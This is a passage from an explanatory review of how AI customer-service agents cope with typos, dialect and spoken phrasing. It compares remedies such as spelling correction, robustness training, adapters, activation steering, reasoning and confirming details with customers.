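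The published statistics include no count of dialect features, so it is unclear how much dialect the messages contained. The two groups wrote almost the same number of words per message (12.6 and 12.4) and were about equally polite. Someone who speaks African American English at home may well use standard English when writing to a shop.

The agent used the right tool with wrong values in 39.0% of tasks with speakers of African American English and 25.2% with speakers of standard English. It may have misread their messages, or they may have asked for something other than what the scenario said. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the customer alone in 62.2% of them, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users. They don't report that share for each dialect.

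ReDial changed only the wording, and GPT-4o lost a similar 11.6 points on it. The match is probably a coincidence, because most of that loss came from planning problems, which have little in common with tasks like returning a lamp.

The 20.3-point calibration error also doesn't measure how well a simulated speaker of African American English would predict results, because none of the simulated users wrote in the dialect. The study's closest test gave the simulated user a name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, but this produced no obvious linguistic markers. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria.

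Such changes are hard to interpret because the researchers re-sorted the tasks into levels after each change to the simulator. When they merely told the simulated user to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to another level. The calibration error then fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American English and rose by 2.4 for speakers of standard English. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) avoids the re-sorting by averaging each task's difficulty over all the simulators it tests.

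A better simulator can reduce the overall calibration error. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports an error of 6.9 points on τ-bench for a model trained to play the user and 18.8 for GPT-5.5 in the same role. These figures pool all users and use different difficulty levels from *Lost in Simulation*, so they can't be compared with its 11.7 and 20.3. *MIMESIS* also warns that a simulator can match people's communication style without making the tasks as difficult as people do.

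A tester could isolate the effect of dialect by recruiting people who use both African American English and standard English and having each of them do some tasks in one and some in the other, so that differences between people cancel out. Simulated users could then do the same tasks in both varieties. If dialect lowered the agent's performance as much with simulated users as with people, testers would have good reason to use simulated users in place of real speakers on similar tasks.

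## Making assistants less sensitive to wording and errors

If an agent does worse with misspelled or dialect messages, its developers can correct each message before the agent reads it, train the agent on such messages, adjust its internal activations, let it reason longer, or have it check details with the customer. All of these have drawbacks, and few studies have tested them on whole conversations.

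### Correcting the message first

A spelling corrector would fix a message like "I wnat to retrun the desk lamp" before it reaches the agent. In 2019 Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton tested this approach on BERT, an older language model, classifying texts as positive or negative. Changing one character, chosen to do the most damage, lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. Adding a word recognition model in front of BERT raised it to 75%. Correction can therefore undo much of a large loss, but ordinary typos lower current models' accuracy far less, so there is less to recover.

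A corrector can also introduce errors. It may change the surname Brandt to "Brand", and the agent then searches for the wrong customer. In a live chat, unlike in a test, nobody has a list of the values to protect. A developer could make the corrector skip words that contain digits or start with a capital letter, but many customers type everything in lower case. It is safer to give the agent both the original and the corrected message, so that it can try the other spelling if a search finds nobody.

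Rewriting dialect into standard English is riskier, because the rewriting model has to understand a dialect that the agent is assumed not to understand. When Nadia Brandt writes "I been sent the lamp back", she means that she returned it long ago. A careless rewrite might turn this into "I have been sent the lamp back", which would mean that the shop had sent it to her.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) criticises a 2025 system by Klisura and colleagues that translates dialect questions into standard English before a model answers them. The paper objects that translation erases the dialect and leaves the model's bias in place. This objection matters most when an assistant edits or continues the user's own text. It matters less for a customer returning a lamp, who never sees the translated message and mainly needs it to be accurate.

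For the same study's tests, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash translate 17,495 tweets from African American English into standard English. Sixteen attempts failed outright, ten of them because a safety filter blocked the tweet. Three native speakers then checked 2,000 translations. All three gave the same verdict 91.3% of the time, which the study's summary reports as "91.3% semantic agreement". This figure doesn't establish how many translations kept the original meaning, though that share may well be high.

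Cleaning up speech transcripts has a poor record too, as the results from HIVE showed.

### Training an agent on altered tasks

Zhou and colleagues, who built AgentRobustBench, also tried to train an agent to withstand the benchmark's alterations. Their training method, ToolRL-DR, uses an idea from robotics called domain randomization. A robot trained in simulations with varied textures, weights and friction is less likely to fail when the real world differs from any one simulation.

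The experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on an altered version of a public set of about 4,000 tool-use tasks. The model wrote four answers to each task, and a program gave each answer up to one point for its format and up to three for the right tool and argument values. Training made the answers that scored above the average of the four more likely. It took a little over nine hours on two workstation graphics cards.

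The training tasks were split equally among 16 kinds of alteration, 12 of which changed the list of tools. Only about 244 of the 3,905 tasks had typos, and about another 244 had a reworded request.

Zhou and colleagues report that ToolRL-DR closed about 27% of the gap between clean and altered tasks when the alterations were misleading tool information or runtime errors. Misleading information lowered the score by 45.0 percentage points in a model trained the same way on clean tasks, and by 33.1 points with ToolRL-DR. Runtime errors lowered it by 31.5 and 23.1 points, respectively. ToolRL-DR made less difference when customers' wording changed. The table shows the percentage of the 199 test tasks solved.

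| Training tasks | Clean request | With typos | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 63.8 | 56.3 | 64.3 |
| Half altered | 65.8 | 57.3 | 62.3 |
| All altered | 64.3 | 60.3 | 65.3 |

The agent trained only on altered tasks solved eight more misspelled tasks and two more reworded tasks than the agent trained on clean tasks. A net gain of eight is significant by McNemar's test only if there are at most 12 tasks that one agent solved and the other failed, and two separately trained models probably differ on more. Rewording hadn't lowered the score of the agent trained on clean tasks, so there was almost nothing to improve on the reworded tasks.

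Zhou and colleagues also report a dose response, in which training on more altered tasks leads to smaller losses, but their results for wording don't support this. The agent trained with half its tasks altered lost 8.5 points to typos, while the one trained with none altered lost 7.5. Encouragingly, training on altered tasks did not measurably lower accuracy on clean ones.

Hu and colleagues couldn't avoid that drawback when they tried to train Llama-3.1-8B to handle spoken phrasing. They used a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model without changing its original ones. They had the model answer the clean questions, kept the correct answers, and trained the adapter to make the model give the same answers to spoken versions of those questions. The table shows accuracy in percent on spoken versions not used in training.

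| Adapter | Clean | Conversational | Prepared talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 57.2 | 60.2 |
| Large, trained hard | 58.0 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Small, trained gently | 60.3 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Small, with internal states pulled towards the clean ones | 60.2 | 56.5 | 58.2 |

The large adapter closed the gap between clean and conversational questions, but mostly by lowering clean accuracy, which fell 2.9 points while conversational accuracy rose only 1.1. The small adapters barely affected clean accuracy but didn't help with speech. Training the model to attend less to words like "um" didn't help either, which fits the earlier finding that deleting the fillers doesn't recover the lost accuracy.

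Hu and colleagues conclude from this that lightweight training can't remove the harm from altered input, which is too broad because they tried a few settings on one model and trained it only on spoken phrasing. They didn't test whether such an adapter could handle typos. Training has had some success with speech recognition errors, which Hu and colleagues' transcripts don't contain. Binici and colleagues (2025) trained models that summarise medical conversations on synthetic recognition errors, and this prevented part of the damage such errors cause.

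### More training on dialect text

Work on dialect has used adapters for longer. In 2023, Held and colleagues introduced TADA, which trains an adapter to make a model's internal representation of a dialect sentence resemble that of the standard version. That year, Xiao and colleagues also introduced HyperLoRA, which generated adapters from linguists' descriptions of a dialect's features, so it could cover dialects that had no training text. Both methods were for tests of language understanding. LoRDD, which Srirag and colleagues published in 2025, applied dialect adapters to the type of model behind chat assistants, but for specific tasks.

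Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, changed the whole model instead. They continued pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in large amounts of text, on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from many countries. They used 18 varieties, including Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican English. Then they fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions in standard English.

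The next table shows scores on GLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks, and on VALUE's version of it in African American English.

| Model and test | Original | After the dialect text | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard English | 68.4 | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, African American English | 56.1 | 50.3 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard English | 52.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 |
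| Llama-3.1-8B, African American English | 43.2 | 38.8 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B, standard English | 62.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B, African American English | 52.8 | 42.3 | 43.7 |

The dialect text lowered every score. Fine-tuning then raised Qwen's score in African American English well above its original level, returned Llama's to about its original level, and left Gemma's nine points below. The gap between the two kinds of English narrowed in all three models, but Gemma's shrank from 10.0 points to 7.1 because its score in standard English fell more than its score in African American English. Reporting only the gap would make this look like an improvement, although speakers of both would get worse answers.

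Qwen's gain may not come from the dialect text at all, because the comparison has no version of the model that was fine-tuned without training on the corpus. African American English is also a hard test for this corpus, which is organised by country. But results in British, Indian and Australian English were mixed too. In sentiment recognition, Qwen rose from 86.1 to 90.2, while Llama fell from 87.1 to 84.7 and Gemma from 85.2 to 82.5.

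General ability can also suffer. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Qwen fell from 70.0 to 53.7 after the two stages. A third stage, in which the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, raised it to 74.2. A different third-stage method lowered Llama's score to 30.7, compared with 46.5 originally. But Khan and colleagues (2025) narrowed a similar gap for Québec French with little loss on other tests.

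### Steering a model's activations

Steering changes a model's behaviour while it is running, without changing its weights. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* uses steering against models' bias towards standard English wording. The researchers first measured this bias in six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the beginning of a tweet in African American English and had it choose between two continuations. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

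The standard continuations were also more predictable for all six models, even after a beginning in dialect. The preference for standard English was strongest in text with double negatives such as "ain't nobody". Part of this preference may be for tidier text rather than against dialect, because people wrote the dialect tweets, with the irregular spelling of social media, while Gemini wrote the standard versions. Gemini also translated the standard versions back into dialect, so comparing its two versions would show how much of the preference is for tidy text.

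In a second test, models labelled each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. To reduce the effect of translation errors, the researchers looked only at tweets that a model labelled the same way in the original and in Gemini's back-translation. The models still gave the standard English version a different label 13 to 48% of the time, depending on the model.

Their remedy has three steps:

1. They run the model on 7,000 tweets and their standard translations and record the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. In each layer, the average difference between the two versions gives a direction from standard English towards dialect.
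2. They find the layers that matter most. In 1,200 other examples, they add noise to the dialect words, then restore the original activations in one layer at a time. They keep the four layers where this does most to bring back the preference for a dialect continuation.
3. While the model is running, a program adds the direction to the activations in those four layers:

new activations = old activations + β × w × direction

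Here β is the overall strength and w is the layer's share of it. With β = 0 the model is unchanged.

The table shows how often each model chose the dialect continuation after a beginning in dialect, in percent.

| Model | Original | LoRA adapter | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3 | 45.1 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3 | 32.6 | 42.7 | 56.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 43.8 | 50.9 | 66.2 |
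| Gemma 3 27B | 42.9 | 51.8 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3 | 53.7 | 65.4 |

Steering worked better than the adapter in every model, and better than asking for the dialect in the prompt. The side effects were mostly small. When a text began in standard English, the models still chose the standard continuation about as often as before. Accuracy on exam questions and school arithmetic changed by at most 2.5 points. But standard English text became 19% less predictable for Phi-3.

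Gemma's result is puzzling. In the initial audit, the unsteered model chose the dialect continuation 63.4% of the time, more often than the steered model did in this table. The researchers say the two experiments used different samples, but with 2,000 test pairs, a 20-point difference is too large to be due to chance, so something else must have changed between the experiments.

Three native speakers from the research team also compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 texts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered one a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the unsteered one in 10%.

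Little of this shows whether steering would help an agent carry out a request. The closest evidence is the sentiment test, where steering raised the share of tweets that got the same label in both versions by 4 to 14 percentage points. But the researchers didn't check the labels against correct ones, and two matching labels can both be wrong.

Steering also pushes the assistant's replies towards dialect, which many customers may not want from a shop. It requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't use it.

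### Reasoning before answering

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Hu and colleagues tested whether this helps by running Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning on the same 164 arithmetic problems. Reasoning raised accuracy on the clean problems from 78.7% to 88.4%. The table shows how many points accuracy fell with each alteration, compared with the clean score in the same mode.

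| Alteration | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | -7.3 | No measurable change |
| Neighbouring keys | -6.8 | -1.8 |
| Added fillers | -2.3 | -1.2 |
| Prepared talk | -4.3 | -4.3 |
| Conversational speech | -6.4 | -5.5 |
| Compressed speech | -27.0 | -33.5 |

Reasoning removed most of the loss from typing errors but little of the loss from spoken phrasing. Hu and colleagues think this is because reasoning makes up for changes that keep the original tokens, but not for changes that destroy them.

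Their own results contradict this. Replacing a letter at random usually destroys the word's token, so if this were true, random letters would still have lowered accuracy when the model reasoned, but the loss disappeared completely.

A more likely explanation is that a misspelling leaves the structure of the problem intact. A model that writes out its reasoning can restate "lacp" as "lamp" and continue with the right word. In the spoken version of the DVD problem, every word is readable, but the model applies the limit to the wrong discs and then reasons carefully about the wrong problem. Compression sometimes removes a fact, and reasoning cannot recover it. Reading the model's written reasoning would show whether it corrects the misspelled words.

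Reasoning still raised the model's accuracy on spoken questions. The model solved about 83% of the conversational problems with reasoning and 72% without it. It also scored higher on the harder version with reasoning than on the clean version without it.

The test covered one model and 164 problems. Each problem is worth 0.6 points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. The typo result also conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' result for GPT-5.4, whose losses from typos grew with extended reasoning. Reasoning can't repair typos in digits, but that doesn't explain why the losses grew.

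Reasoning also takes time and computing power. HIVE's main tests limited each answer to between 256 and 512 tokens. With reasoning on, Qwen3 reached the limit before giving an answer and scored near zero on programming tasks, so Hu and colleagues turned reasoning off. A text agent can have a higher limit, but a voice agent has less time to reason because callers won't wait long in silence.

### Checking with the customer

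None of these methods can recover an order number that the customer mistyped or the agent misheard. Only the customer knows the right one, so the agent has to ask.

One way to catch errors is for the assistant to read the value back to the user. In an invented example, a speech recogniser gets 15% of order numbers wrong, and callers notice four out of five mistakes when the assistant repeats the number. The share of calls that continue with a wrong number then falls from 15% to 3%. However, every caller has to listen to the number, and 12% have to say it again.

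Reading back what the agent found in the database may work better than reading back the order number. Nadia Brandt can easily reject "I have a floor lamp that you ordered in May" if it's wrong, but she could easily miss a wrong digit in "W5038460". Reading back the record also catches cases where the number exists but belongs to another order.

Asking callers to spell a name doesn't always help, because agents can mishear letters too, as they did in τ-Voice. Every agent in that test had instructions to ask for spellings, so the test doesn't show how many errors the instruction prevented. A tester could measure that by running the same calls with and without it.

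Confirmation makes most sense before an action that is hard to undo, such as a refund to a card. A wrong search wastes only a few seconds, so confirming each one would annoy the customer for little benefit. Before asking for confirmation, the agent can check whether the order belongs to the caller, without any effort from the customer.

Having someone to ask helps only if the agent notices that something is wrong, as the losses from missing details in AgentPerturb suggest. It can also ask the wrong question. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent that received a timeout error while looking up a bank balance and asked the customer for her access token again. The token was fine, and the agent only needed to repeat the call.

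Training can make agents less likely to ask users for clarification. In ToolRL-DR, a reply asking the customer to confirm an order number would earn no correctness points, because the scoring program awards them only for the right tool call. After training on altered tasks, the agent failed 702 of the tasks with runtime errors instead of 808. It made no tool call in 34% of these failures, down from 47%, and made a wrong call in the rest. Continuing to make tool calls is useful after a timeout, but when an order number is doubtful, it could lead the agent to return the wrong item. The training tasks should therefore include some where asking is the right answer.

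Simulated users probably make confirmation look more effective than it is. A language model with the right order number in its instructions will usually correct a wrong digit when the assistant reads the number back, while a distracted person may just say yes. Tests of confirmation should therefore include simulated customers who miss some mistakes, ideally at a rate taken from recorded calls.

### Unseen alterations and real users

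A remedy that works only on the alterations used in training is of limited use, because customers make mistakes that testers didn't anticipate. Zhou and colleagues trained an agent on tasks with altered wording and duplicate tools, then tested it on tasks with misleading tool information, which it had never seen. It solved 23.0% of them, compared with 18.8% for an agent trained on clean tasks. An agent whose training set was the same size but also included misleading information solved 30.3%. The first agent's gain over clean training was therefore a little more than a third of this agent's gain.

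They have no such result for customers' wording. Their test requests were new to the agent, but it had trained on the same kinds of typos and rewording. HIVE's adapter was likewise tested on new versions of spoken styles it had trained on, and the steering study derived its steering direction from the same collection of tweets it used for testing. A stricter test would use a kind of variation that was left out of training. For example, a developer could train an agent on neighbouring-key errors and test it on transpositions, or train it on program-generated dialect and test it on the rewrites by speakers in ReDial.

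Evidence from real users is even scarcer. The steering study used tweets written by real people, but none were requests to an agent. Suh and colleagues had people compare trained assistants, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spelling or dialect.

A company could learn more by randomly assigning customers to the old or the retrained agent and comparing how often each group gets the help it wanted. The test would need many conversations because the improvement could be small. If typos make an agent fail 4 percentage points more often and affect one message in five, even a perfect remedy would raise overall success by less than one percentage point.
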